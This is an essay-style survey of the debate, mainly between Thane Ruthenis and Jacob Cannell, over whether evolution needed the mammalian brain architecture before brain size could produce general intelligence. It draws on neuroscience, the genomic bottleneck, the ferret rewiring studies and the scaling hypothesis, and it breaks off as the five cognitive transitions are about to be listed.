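# Whether evolution had to discover the mammalian brain architecture before scaling could produce general intelligence

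## What the question asks and the biology it rests on

All mammals, from mice to humans, have brains built on one general plan. Humans have a very large version of it and are the only species with language and advanced technology. Researchers disagree about how much of human intelligence comes from the plan and how much from the size. In historical terms, the question is whether evolution had to produce the mammalian brain before growth in size could make some mammal generally intelligent, or whether growth would have done the same for almost any brain that can learn.

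The question in this form comes from a December 2023 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Thane Ruthenis, who writes there about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), had posted *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis argued that the language models of the day were too unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, for anyone to learn much from them about its dangers. Jacob Cannell, founder of the computing company Vast.ai, objected in the comments. Cannell had argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that the brain is a general-purpose learner rather than a collection of specialised, evolved modules. He also thought the human brain differed little from the brains of other primates except in size.

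Ruthenis first suggested that evolution had needed something like the primate brain architecture to reach general intelligence. Cannell answered that a mouse already has all the core components of a human brain, only smaller. Ruthenis then suggested that evolution might instead have needed the mammalian architecture. He also asked whether any taxon (a named group in the tree of life, such as primates or birds) had a brain architecture that had to appear before "raw scaling" could produce a generally intelligent species. "Not really", Cannell replied, because evolution had arrived at similar architectures in many separate lineages, including whales, elephants, some birds and even octopuses. Ruthenis still disagreed at the end, but wrote that he now better understood what would count as evidence either way.

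By "Not really," Cannell rejected the idea that evolution could have reached a general learning architecture only through some particular branch of the tree of life. He did not claim that size alone is enough, since his view starts from a brain that already has such an architecture.

Neither man defined the main terms. Architecture means the parts of a brain or artificial network, how they connect and the rules by which they learn, but not the number of units. Scale means the number of neurons and synapses in a brain, or the parameters (adjustable numbers), data and computation that go into an artificial network. The knowledge and skills an individual learns are separate from both. A child's method for adding two long numbers depends on architecture, scale and schooling, and no gene specifies it.

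General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve many unlike problems, including new ones. By that definition it comes in degrees, and an ape or a crow may have quite a lot of it. The human level, with language and a culture that accumulates over generations, is far higher. Part of the disagreement on LessWrong came from this difference. Cannell was willing to call many animals generally intelligent and treated language as the sharp threshold, while Ruthenis thought a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. It is also unclear whether other species have a single general ability. *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, describes the evidence for such an ability as well accepted in humans but thin and somewhat conflicting in other animals.

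### Three readings

Evolution "discovers" an architecture when mutation and selection happen to produce it in some lineage. The claim that the mammalian brain architecture had to come first can mean at least three things.

The weakest version of the claim is that some architecture capable of learning had to exist before extra neurons were of much use. Ruthenis defended it with an extreme case, arguing that a system that discards its input and uses vast amounts of computation to process random numbers will never become intelligent, however large it gets. A counterexample would be an animal whose genes fixed its every response but which became generally intelligent through growth alone. That is nearly a contradiction, since general intelligence includes learning by definition. This version is therefore almost certainly true, but it is not very informative without specifying how much the architecture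 has to contain. If the brain of an early fish had enough, evolution met the condition roughly half a billion years ago.

A stronger version of the claim is that the mammalian architecture in particular had to come first. A generally intelligent animal whose brain lacks the features peculiar to mammals would be a counterexample, and crows, parrots and octopuses are the obvious candidates. Whether they qualify depends on how general intelligence is defined. If it means human-level intelligence, no living animal can be a counterexample, because the only species that has reached that level is a mammal. The lack of counterexamples would then be only weak support for the claim, since there are no other cases to test it against.

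On the third reading, the architecture was so hard for evolution to find that most lineages (or most planets) would never get it. Similar architectures arising independently in several lineages would count against this. One clever bird species would not be enough to refute it, since luck could explain two cases. AI Impacts treats the comparison of birds with primates as a partial test. Equal performance from differently organised brains would mean that more than one architecture works and, more speculatively, that working architectures are fairly easy to find once there are enough neurons or enough energy. If primates did markedly better for their number of neurons, design would seem to be the limiting factor.

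The second and third claims are independent, though the phrase "had to discover" combines them. The mammalian plan might be indispensable and also easy enough to evolve that it was likely to appear eventually. Or it might be an unlikely accident and only one of many routes to the same abilities.

"Had to" is also ambiguous about what the architecture was necessary for. It is nearly trivial that humans could not have evolved without it, since humans are mammals and do much of their thinking with the part of the brain that only mammals have. But that does not show that general intelligence required it. A much bolder claim is that no animal could have become generally intelligent without the mammalian plan, given the limits that food, growth and genes place on living tissue. The boldest claim is that no intelligent system could do without it, machines included. A generally intelligent octopus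 would refute both of the bold claims, while a generally intelligent machine without the mammalian plan would refute only the one about all systems, because machines do not face the same biological limits. Ruthenis's question was about evolution and therefore about animals, although both men cared about it because of what it might imply for machines.

### The parts of the brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires an electrical pulse along a thin fibre when the combined signal is strong enough. The pulse reaches other neurons at synapses, junctions where one cell affects the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses strengthen or weaken with experience, and most neuroscientists think this is the main physical basis of learning. Nearly all animals have neurons and synapses; sponges are the best-known exception.

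The vertebrate brain has a hindbrain, a midbrain and a forebrain. Much of the hindbrain and midbrain controls basic functions such as breathing, balance and turning towards a sound. The upper part of the forebrain is the pallium. The basal ganglia, below it, are clusters of neurons that help to select actions and learn from reward. The thalamus, deeper in, passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin up to the pallium. In mammals, the cortex also sends signals down to the thalamus, and some thalamic clusters relay them to other regions of cortex (Bertrand and Krubitzer, 2025, *The functional adaptations of mammalian brain structures through a behavioural ecology lens*).

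The hippocampus, at the edge of the pallium, is important for memory of places and events. The cerebellum, part of the hindbrain, consists largely of tiny, densely packed neurons and usually holds most of the neurons in a mammal's brain. Biologists long thought of it as an organ for controlling movement, but AI Impacts cites more recent findings that it also plays some part in human thought.

The neocortex, which makes up most of the mammalian pallium, is a sheet of tissue with six layers of cells parallel to its surface. Neurons also form vertical columns that run through the layers. Each column exchanges signals with its neighbours and sends fibres to distant columns. The layered pattern is much the same, with local variations, in regions that handle sight, touch and planning. Anatomists divide the sheet into fields, each with its own connections and function. Bertrand and Krubitzer list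 a basic set found in every mammal examined so far, including areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement. The set is so stable that blind mole rats still have a recognisable primary visual area, although there is no evidence that they use it.

Most of these parts are much older than mammals. All vertebrates have a pallium, basal ganglia, a thalamus and some counterpart of the hippocampus. All jawed vertebrates have a cerebellum, while lampreys, which are jawless fish, have at most a rudimentary one. Only mammals have a neocortex, though birds also have a large pallium, with a different layout. Bertrand and Krubitzer add that the cerebellar hemispheres, the two large side lobes of the cerebellum, are also unique to mammals.

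"The mammalian brain architecture" can mean two things. In the narrow sense, it is the six-layered neocortex and its two-way connections with the thalamus, which are found only in mammals. In the loose sense, it is the whole set of structures that mammals share with fish, including the pallium, thalamus and basal ganglia, and so it is found in many lineages.

### The family tree

The strength of the evidence from intelligent birds and octopuses depends on what their ancestors had in common with those of mammals. The dates below are approximate. Dates for the oldest splits between lineages rest largely on DNA comparisons between living species, and estimates from different methods can differ by tens of millions of years.

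| Split | When (millions of years ago) |
|---|---|
| The line leading to vertebrates from the line leading to octopuses and insects | 550–600, possibly earlier |
| Octopuses from insects | more than 500 |
| Lampreys and other jawless fish from jawed vertebrates | about 500 |
| The line leading to mammals from the line leading to birds and reptiles | about 320 |
| Primates from their nearest mammal relatives | 65–90 (oldest clear fossils about 56) |
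| Apes from Old World monkeys | 25–30 |
| Humans from chimpanzees | 6–8 |

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a small, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system, so any elaborate organisation in an octopus brain evolved separately. Birds share a more recent ancestor with mammals, the ancestor of all amniotes (mammals, birds and reptiles). According to Bertrand and Krubitzer, that ancestor already had a pallium above a set of basal ganglia, and the pallium included a hippocampus and an upper region that later became the neocortex in mammals. A generally intelligent bird would therefore count against the need for a neocortex but could not count against the need for the older vertebrate plan, while a generally intelligent octopus could count against both.

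It is uncertain when the neocortex appeared, because brains rarely fossilise. Palaeontologists study endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the skull, and look for a groove that marks the lower border of the neocortex. Bertrand and Krubitzer report that mammals of the Cretaceous, 143 to 66 million years ago, probably had this groove and that the extinct relatives of mammals did not, which suggests that the neocortex expanded only after true mammals had branched off. But the groove does not always leave a mark, so its absence from an endocast is weak evidence. The smell-processing bulbs at the front of the brain enlarged earlier, followed by the cerebrum, the large upper mass of the brain, both before true mammals existed. Endocasts of the multituberculates, an extinct group of early mammals, show no sign of the hemispheres of the cerebellum, so either the hemispheres evolved more than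 once or that group had lost most of theirs. The mammalian brain plan looks like the result of a series of changes over a very long time, which complicates any estimate of how improbable its evolution was.

Even so, the mammalian brain plan clearly existed many tens of millions of years before the human line began. That order doesn't show that the plan was necessary for general intelligence, since mammals also had fur long before any of them had a large brain.

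### Why scale and architecture are hard to separate

AI Impacts sorts explanations of why some species are more intelligent than others into two classes, "More is Better" (more brain tissue, neurons, or synapses) and "Structural Improvements" (a better arrangement of the tissue, or better neurons). It accepts that both kinds of change contributed to higher intelligence but considers their relative contributions poorly understood.

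An engineer can double the number of units in an artificial network without changing the rest of the design, but a brain cannot grow this way for long. If every neuron sends a fibre to every other, 1,000 neurons need about one million fibres and 2,000 neurons need about four million. A growing brain must therefore devote more and more of its volume to fibres or connect each neuron to a smaller fraction of the others, and the second option changes the wiring.

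Bertrand and Krubitzer put the number of cortical fields at around 15 to 20 in small-brained mammals such as rats and at up to 300 in humans. This could be one architecture at two sizes, since the tissue is the same six-layered sheet and the extra fields may simply result from having more of it. It could also be a new architecture, since architecture includes how the parts connect. Twenty fields form 190 possible pairs and 300 fields form 44,850, so a human cortex has room for routes between fields that a rat's does not. Embryology does not settle the question either. The cortex expanded in mammals because the cells that give rise to neurons changed how they divide, and a genetic change of that kind could alter the number of neurons and the layout of the fields at once.

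The natural remedy is to compare animals with similar numbers of neurons but differently organised brains. Birds are the only living group with a different forebrain layout whose neuron counts overlap with those of primates, which is why AI Impacts chose them. But a parrot and a monkey also differ in body, temperament, how easily people can study them, and the abilities their ways of life have favoured. Any of these could produce or hide a difference in measured intelligence.

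## The view that scale is enough once a brain can learn anything

Cannell's answer of "Not really" in 2023 drew on a theory of the brain he had published eight years earlier in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He proposed that evolution gives an animal a way of learning and little else, and that nearly everything an adult human can do comes from running that process for years in a large brain. If so, a lineage that already has a general learner can become intelligent with only more neurons and synapses, and more time and experience to learn from.

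A universal learning machine, in Cannell's sense, starts with a prior, a utility function and a learning algorithm. The prior is whatever the system has before any experience, chiefly its initial wiring. The utility function scores outcomes, as the reward system does in animals. The learning algorithm keeps revising the system's internal program to improve those scores. Most of the program that connects sensory signals to muscle commands develops through experience.

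Cannell allowed that evolution could put any skill into the prior, but he claimed that in real brains it put in very little, measured in bits, compared with what an adult has learned. A newborn has the learning and reward machinery, a rough overall layout and a small library of simple ready-made circuits, which he compared to a computer's operating system. He thought these parts work together in the development of taste, for example. Infants start with taste detectors and a few simple likes and dislikes. Feedback from digestion and general health then revises those preferences, which is how some adults come to enjoy coffee.

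"Universal" is best taken to mean that the system could acquire any skill that people or animals acquire, given enough capacity, time and data. A stronger reading would conflict with a theorem that every learning algorithm does badly on some kind of data, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) cites in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. Cannell also conceded that learning is computationally hard and that any workable learner depends on a good prior.

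Cannell wrote that a small universal learner can in theory represent anything that a planet-sized one can, just as a small computer can in principle run any program. In practice, though, differences in size can become differences in kind. He concluded that an animal's failure to learn something doesn't show that it lacks a universal learner, any more than an old processor's slowness shows that it isn't a general-purpose computer. The inference is sound, but it means that almost no failure to learn can count against the theory unless someone states in advance how much capacity a skill should need.

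### Learned skills or evolved modules

Cannell set his theory against evolved modularity, which the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby popularised. They held that natural selection built many separate mental programs, each for a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly, such as recognising faces, finding food or watching for predators. They described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". In their view, people still learn, but mostly by filling in details within a program, such as whose face is whose.

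The disagreement over how much task-specific information the genes carry bears directly on whether scale is enough. If human reasoning and language depend on modules that other apes lack, evolution had to produce those modules, and enlarging an ape's brain would have made the ape cleverer without giving it these abilities. But if learning can build the same abilities from general-purpose tissue, enlargement might have been enough.

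### Evidence from the cortex

Cannell's view starts from the work of the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who found in the 1950s that the neurons stacked in one vertical column of a cat's cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch. Mountcastle later proposed that every region of the neocortex contains much the same circuit, so that a region's job depends mainly on what it connects to. Cannell took this uniformity as a sign that the cortex is general-purpose tissue. However, Zador notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring but also their own peculiarities, and Cannell himself mentioned that some motor cortex has larger output neurons.

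Anatomy alone cannot show that one brain region could do another's work. For evidence of that, Cannell relied mainly on an experiment by Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. They studied ferrets whose eyes sent signals to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which does not touch the cortex. Researchers operate on newborns, damaging a midbrain structure that the optic nerve normally reaches and cutting the fibres that carry sound to the thalamus. Some fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory part of the thalamus, which passes visual signals to the auditory cortex. At birth the fibres from the thalamus have not yet reached the cortex, so the auditory cortex develops with visual input from the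 start.

In normal visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond best to edges tilted at the same angle, and groups with different preferred angles form an orderly map. Sharma and colleagues found such groups in the rewired auditory cortex. A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use them. Researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, and destroyed the usual relay for vision in the thalamus so that the ferrets had to depend mainly on the new route. The ferrets still identified a light as a light, but lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well.

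The rewired cortex did not fully become visual cortex. Mriganka Sur, who led the work, told MIT News that it had a "less graceful organization" than normal visual cortex. Cannell acknowledged that it worked less well and suggested that the crude surgery might be partly responsible. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a critical review, makes the more basic objection that the ferrets only had to detect a light and tell it from a sound. They did not have to distinguish a vertical line from a slanted one, so the task did not show that they could use the new map of angles. In the review's interpretation, the auditory cortex performed a generic computation, signal detection, on an unfamiliar input.

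That reading counts against Cannell's statement that auditory cortex "can become visual cortex", but it is compatible with his larger theory that all cortex performs the same generic computation. The difficulty is knowing how many kinds of task that computation can handle. Hearing and vision both require finding patterns in a stream of signals, and two regions that can each do this might still be unable to plan a route or learn a grammar. A reader of Cannell's essay asked whether anyone had rewired cortex for a drastically different purpose, for example by sending sensory signals to motor cortex. Cannell vaguely remembered such work but could not name anything specific.

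Cannell also cited two kinds of evidence from people. The first was sensory substitution, in which a device delivers information through an unusual channel. Blind users can learn a primitive form of sight from a device that turns camera images into patterns of stimulation on the tongue, for example. The second was echolocation. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, and brain scans from 2011 showed that they processed the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. None of their ancestors had navigated by echoes, so evolution can hardly have built a human module for it.

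A commenter, V_V, objected that none of these substitutes works as well as the original sense, and that the brain might be routing the new signals to specialised regions that were still intact. Cannell replied that electrodes in the ferrets and scans of the echolocators had located the activity in the repurposed cortex. His reply answers the routing objection well but doesn't explain the difference in quality. A region might be able to learn many functions and still have an inherited advantage at one of them.

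All of these experiments used mammals. They support the idea that the neocortex is a flexible learner, but they are also consistent with the view that evolution first had to produce a neocortex.

### What a genome has room for

Cannell's other argument depends on how little information genes can carry. Each base pair in DNA has four possible forms, so it holds 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and a full wiring list would need a target neuron for each one. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 37 yes-or-no choices distinguish about 137 billion possibilities. The whole list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

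Zador works through this calculation and calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He puts the shortfall at a factor of a million or more, although his own figures give about 600,000. The practical shortfall must be larger, because the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Such a list is possible for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, whose wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next. In a large brain, genes can only supply rules by which the wiring grows. Cannell pointed out that such rules allow a brain to grow larger with few additional genetic instructions. The main visual area of the human cortex has some 200 million neurons, but it need not require more instructions than a much smaller area, since development can repeat one pattern many times.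 This is probably the most useful part of the genome argument for his case, because it explains how evolution could have scaled up a brain quickly once a workable pattern existed.

The human genome's 750 megabytes could easily encode the modules that Cosmides and Tooby described, provided that development can build each one from compact instructions. A short rule can generate an enormous structure, and one per cent of that space could hold the complete works of Shakespeare. The genome's size therefore doesn't show that adults learn most of their skills from scratch.

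Cannell went much further, estimating that 99.999 per cent of the information in an adult human mind comes from culture. Even if he were right, the amount of information from each source would be a poor guide to its importance. A few inherited bits that make a baby look at faces could influence what the child learns for years.

He also argued that evolution should favour short genetic programs, because they are easier to find and a cell uses energy to copy each extra bit. He admitted that he could not quantify these pressures. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, which makes the energy needed for copying look modest.

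### The same arithmetic, used for innate wiring

Zador used the bottleneck to argue that evolution must have supplied much of the brain's wiring. A colt walks within hours, a squirrel jumps between trees within months, and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches. He doubts that even an extremely good learning algorithm could achieve so much with so little experience. In his most striking example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents would have dug.

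Natural selection can favour inborn skills over learned ones. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, and a competitor that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. If the adults are equally good, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month and they breed sooner. Learning has the advantage when it leads to better adult performance, as it may where conditions change within a single lifetime.

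Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, used artificial networks to test whether a genome that small could carry skills as well as a general plan for growing tissue (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). They trained a network with about 600,000 adjustable connections to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, 322 times smaller, served as the genome. Given labels for two of the large network's units, it output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to it, and rebuilt the large one from the small one's output. Eventually, a newly rebuilt large network recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 98 per cent after full training. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the large network, the score was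 still 79 per cent.

This proves that a compact set of wiring rules can contain a specific skill, but not that a real genome contains many, since a compression of a few hundred times is far below the roughly 600,000 times that a human brain would need. The inherited skill was also narrow. When Shuvaev and colleagues retrained the compressed digit network on pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random connections. However, rules for the early layers of a network for colour photographs helped a new network learn to read house numbers. Some inherited structure can evidently help with more than one task, which is roughly what Cannell meant by a good prior.

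Zador and Cannell agree on much. Zador thinks that the bottleneck pushes evolution towards generic wiring rules that work in many parts of the brain, and he takes seriously the idea that the cortex repeats one basic circuit. He also sees no evidence that the human brain uses a fundamentally new principle that is absent from a mouse's. They differ over how much useful structure the rules build in before learning starts. Zador calls the appearance of the neocortex a major leap and suggests that the step from mouse to human may have been small by comparison. So someone could think that scaling is enough from the mouse upwards and still think that evolution had to achieve something difficult before mice existed.

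### No harder to evolve than an eye

Cannell's 2015 essay was about how brains work. In the 2023 exchange he added a claim about how easily they evolve, which was that the architecture of general intelligence is probably no more complex than a heart or a high-quality eye. As evidence he cited the lineages he had listed for Ruthenis, including some birds that had attained the synaptic capacity of primates with a different forebrain, and octopuses, which had started from entirely different structures. In his view, scale largely determines which lineage develops language and culture first. By scale he meant above all the synaptic capacity of the "upper" brain regions, not brain weight, since elephants and many whales have heavier brains than humans. He thought language took so long to develop because an animal's brain must first control a body in a difficult world, which leaves little spare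 capacity.

His list contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Whales, elephants and primates are all mammals and inherited one brain plan from a common ancestor, so their large brains show that evolution could scale up that plan more than once, not that it found the plan more than once. On his list, only birds and octopuses could show repeated discovery, and birds share the older vertebrate parts of the brain with mammals.

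The comparison with eyes is also weaker than it sounds. Biologists can describe a plausible path from a light-sensitive patch to a cup to an eye with a lens, in which every stage is useful to its owner. Cannell offered no such path for a general learner, and even a fairly simple trait can be hard to evolve if its intermediate stages are useless. The claim that scale predicts which lineage gets language first can be checked against only one case, because only one lineage has language.

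Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, defended a related view about machines in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong form of the hypothesis is that once engineers have a scalable architecture that can be applied fairly uniformly, like the brain's, they need only train ever larger networks on more data for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. Branwen cited Cannell's essay as an example of this view of the brain, and compared large and small networks to the brains of humans and other primates. In a weaker form, which Branwen attributed to the AI company DeepMind, researchers must still find the right algorithms for each part of a mammal-like brain, but can then scale each part.

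Branwen also suggested how scaling alone could produce a new ability. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. While it meets only a few sums, memorising them is the easier solution. Once it meets far more sums than it can store, the general method becomes the more compact way to get them right. A larger network with more varied data may thus learn procedures that a smaller one never does, with no change to the learning rule. This mechanism is plausible, but it assumes that the network's architecture can represent the procedure and that its learning rule can find it.

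Branwen argued in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024) that the drawbacks of general learning usually outweigh its benefits, which would explain why so few animals are very intelligent even if a general learner is easy to evolve. Genes can directly encode a solution to a small recurring problem, and an animal born with that solution avoids a slow, resource-intensive and unreliable search. General intelligence is then worth having only in changeable surroundings and for animals that live long enough to use what they learn. On this account, few lineages would have gained from high intelligence, so its rarity is weak evidence about how hard the architecture was to find.

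### Fixed regions and competent newborns

V_V's main objection to Cannell's theory was that brains are too alike in how their functions are arranged. Vision, hearing and language occupy much the same places in nearly everyone, and many of the positions correspond across species. Artificial networks that start with different random connections end up with their functions spread differently among their units. V_V argued that if the cortex were general-purpose tissue, the positions of its functions should vary in the same way.

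Cannell replied that position matters in a brain in a way it doesn't in a typical artificial network. Long fibres take up space and delay signals, so each function has a best location, and the learning process tends to put it there. The region closest to the visual input becomes the visual region. V_V pointed out that the eyes are at the front of the head and the visual cortex is at the back. Cannell answered that the signals go first to the thalamus, near the centre of the brain, so moving the visual cortex closer to the eyes would gain nothing.

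Evidence from embryology partly supports both sides. According to the review *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Opposing chemical gradients then mark out rough regions, and neural activity helps form the finer structures within each. Genes therefore guide some of the cortex's organisation, although a gradient that marks position is much less specific than a finished circuit for recognising faces. Another of V_V's examples, the consistent division of labour between the left and right halves of the brain, is also hard to explain by wiring distance, since the two halves are nearly mirror images.

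Evidence from brain damage is similarly ambiguous. V_V noted that damage to particular brain regions can remove particular abilities, sometimes permanently, and Zador cites lasting trouble with faces after damage to one small area of cortex. Cannell answered that damage would destroy a learned skill as surely as an inherited one, because both depend on physical tissue. He added that people do recover from strokes, but slowly, because they have to relearn what first took them years. His explanation is less convincing for faces because, as Zador reports, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things at first sight. Cannell allowed that circuits in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, might give the visual cortex a crude start on faces before birth.

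Cannell also used the brainstem to explain competent newborns. V_V had mentioned that horses are large, long-lived and fairly big-brained, yet walk and follow their mothers within hours of birth. Cannell said that the brainstem holds a library of inborn movement circuits and that species draw on it to different degrees. He expected small, short-lived animals to depend on it more, because they have less time and less brain to learn with. He cited experiments in which researchers removed the cortex. Rabbits could still move about fairly well, cats and dogs less well, and large primates hardly at all. V_V replied that these results show how much each species uses its cortex, but not that the cortex acquired its circuits by learning.

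Each of these answers is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test. Cannell can assign any inborn ability, from walking to a preference for faces, to the library of simple circuits, and he never said how large the library could become before the theory failed. He did tell one reader that the brain is "certainly not a pure ULM", and Zador accepts generic wiring. The remaining dispute is about how much is inborn and how much is learned, and that balance may well differ between a mouse and a human.

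### An old architecture, but still an architecture

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked Cannell whether universal learning was supposed to have appeared with the first vertebrates, with social primates, or somewhere between apes with brains of 400 cubic centimetres and early humans with 1,100. He also asked where the threshold lay between humans and bumblebees, which have about a million neurons and can learn from reward.

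Cannell answered that there was no threshold. The core arrangement of brainstem, basal ganglia, thalamus and pallium is at least 500 million years old, he wrote, and the share of behaviour an animal learns during its lifetime rises gradually with brain size and lifespan. This is consistent with his theory, but it changes what "universal" means. If an early fish had the architecture, then a brain can have it and still support only a very limited mind, and nearly all the difference between the fish and a human must come from scale, experience and, in Cannell's account of the human case, culture.

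*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* also describes what the architecture consists of. Much of it is about the basal ganglia, which Cannell compared to a computer's central processor. They form loops with the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum, and he proposed that they control which regions send information to which others. A simplified version with 100 regions has 10,000 possible routes, and the basal ganglia learn to open or close each one. Cannell was unsure whether real brains work exactly this way, but he thought that some such controller lets a brain combine its regions into new procedures. He described the hippocampus as a database and the amygdala, a cluster of neurons involved in emotion, as part of the system that assigns value. Cortical tissue of any size would not be a universal learning machine in his sense without these parts.

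Cannell therefore assumes an architecture, as Branwen does, and denies only that it is rare. An origin 500 million years ago is enough to show that mammals didn't have to invent it, but not that it was easy to invent, since all vertebrates could have inherited it from a single lucky ancestor. To show that it was easy, he needs examples from invertebrates, and the only ones he named were octopuses.

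## The view that a suitable brain design had to come first

Ruthenis agreed with Cannell that the brain learns most of what it does from scratch, that its learning rules are fairly simple, and that the genome specifies little beyond them. He disagreed about what a brain learns. Besides facts and habits, he wrote, a learning system acquires cognitive algorithms, which are step-by-step methods for handling information. In his view, the system's architecture, scale and experience together determine which algorithms it can acquire, and only some combinations let it learn an algorithm for general intelligence.

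Cannell agreed that people learn methods, such as a routine for adding long numbers, as well as stored answers. He and Ruthenis disagreed over whether one algorithm is special. Cannell considered a universal learning machine already general, whereas Ruthenis thought that brains could commonly share a simple learning rule even if most of them could not learn the general algorithm.

### All or nothing

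Ruthenis had described this algorithm earlier in 2023, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He defended his view that general intelligence is binary by comparing it to Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. A system that narrowly misses this requirement can't, however large it gets. Ruthenis thought that minds divide in a similar way. In his view, people can build a mental model of any system, from chess to particle physics, using pen and paper when working memory runs out, while other minds can represent only certain kinds of things.

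In the comments he added that a model of a new situation is useless unless the mind can also plan with it. He imagined a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. The person will see that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game, even an imaginary one. But an animal that finds a new fruit learns both what it is and whether it is good to eat at once, by tasting it. He described general intelligence as a method of planning that works with any model the mind can construct and does not need a reward at every step.

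The binary claim is about mechanism, and visible ability can lag behind it. A general algorithm may at first have access to little of the brain's capacity, or instincts may usually override it. Ruthenis pointed out that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. This lag makes his claim compatible with a gradual historical record but also hard to test, because weak general intelligence can look much like a large stock of specialised routines, whether in a crow or a language model. He noted that the language models of the time could solve an equation whose variable was a made-up word, but he thought they might simply have a template that accepted any word and no way of making new templates.

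One commenter objected that the threshold for Turing-completeness is very low. Rule 110, a simple procedure for updating a row of black and white cells, meets it, and beyond that point systems improve only by getting more memory and better programs. If minds are similar, many animals may have passed the equivalent threshold long ago, and humans may differ mainly because language let them accumulate better concepts. Ruthenis answered that planning with new concepts is a substantial ability in its own right. But when the commenter suggested that many animals might have the general algorithm and run it on poorer content, Ruthenis said he could grant that.

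That concession weakens his case about evolution. A sharp threshold shows that a special design had to come first only if ordinary animal brains fall below it. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis treated humans and some human groups as the only known systems of the relevant kind, which puts the line above the other apes. His evidence for such a line was that people can always work out why an animal's behaviour succeeds. If true generality did not exist, he would expect animals such as octopuses to do useful things that nobody could ever explain. The commenter replied that animal behaviour did baffle people at first, and they came to understand it by pooling observations over many generations. Both accounts fit the facts, and Ruthenis named no feature of the primate or mammalian brain that would make the general algorithm learnable.

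### A design that scales better

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a version of the view that is more specific about brains in *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between two invented characters. In an appendix, the character who believes in scaling notes that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, while large rodent brains have far fewer than their mass would suggest. He infers that primates have an unusually scalable neural architecture and compares it to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which improves more with size than older designs that read text one word at a time. He suggests that the primate design arose by chance in animals whose binocular vision, skilful hands and clever companions made extra intelligence especially valuable. Dean, Corrado and Shlens had already asked whether a scalable cortical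 architecture could explain how humans differ from their closest relatives, in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012).

If Patel's character is right, design and scale each make the other more valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that multiplying a brain's neurons by *r* multiplies its ability by *r*ᵇ, where *b* depends on the design. If *b* is 0.1, a thousand times as many neurons will double the animal's ability. If *b* is 0.3, the same growth will increase it about eightfold. The better design gives a small brain little advantage, but the advantage grows with size. In that case, human intelligence can't be divided into a percentage from design and a percentage from size, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part from its length and a part from its width.

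If two designs work about equally well in small brains, natural selection can't favour one of them for scaling better millions of years later. The scalable design has to spread by chance or because it has some more immediate benefit.

Patel's analogy also conflates two kinds of efficiency. A transformer gets more ability from the same computation. The neuron counts show only that primates fit more neurons into the same mass of brain, which is closer to packing more transistors onto a chip. A monkey might have many more neurons than a rodent with an equally heavy brain without using each neuron any better.

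Cannell accepted that primate brains scale up well but would not call this a new architecture. In the LessWrong exchange he said that primates differ from other mammals mainly in their hyperparameters, the settings (such as the number of layers) that an engineer chooses before training a network. The difference between the two descriptions is partly a matter of wording, but a change in settings is probably easier for evolution to find than a new way of learning.

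### Five changes in the flow of information

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Barron, Halina and Klein suggest how a brain design could spread before any animal needed its full potential. They borrow the idea of a major transition from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who applied it to events such as the origin of chromosomes. A major transition changes what a lineage can evolve later, even if the first animals with it gain no new ability. Barron and colleagues think that such changes in nervous systems spread mainly because they saved resources. The human brain is 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its energy, so doing the same job using less energy can be a large advantage.

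They define a brain's computational architecture by its basic operations, representations, memory and, above all, control flow, which is how information moves between parts on its way from the senses to the muscles. They propose five transitions.

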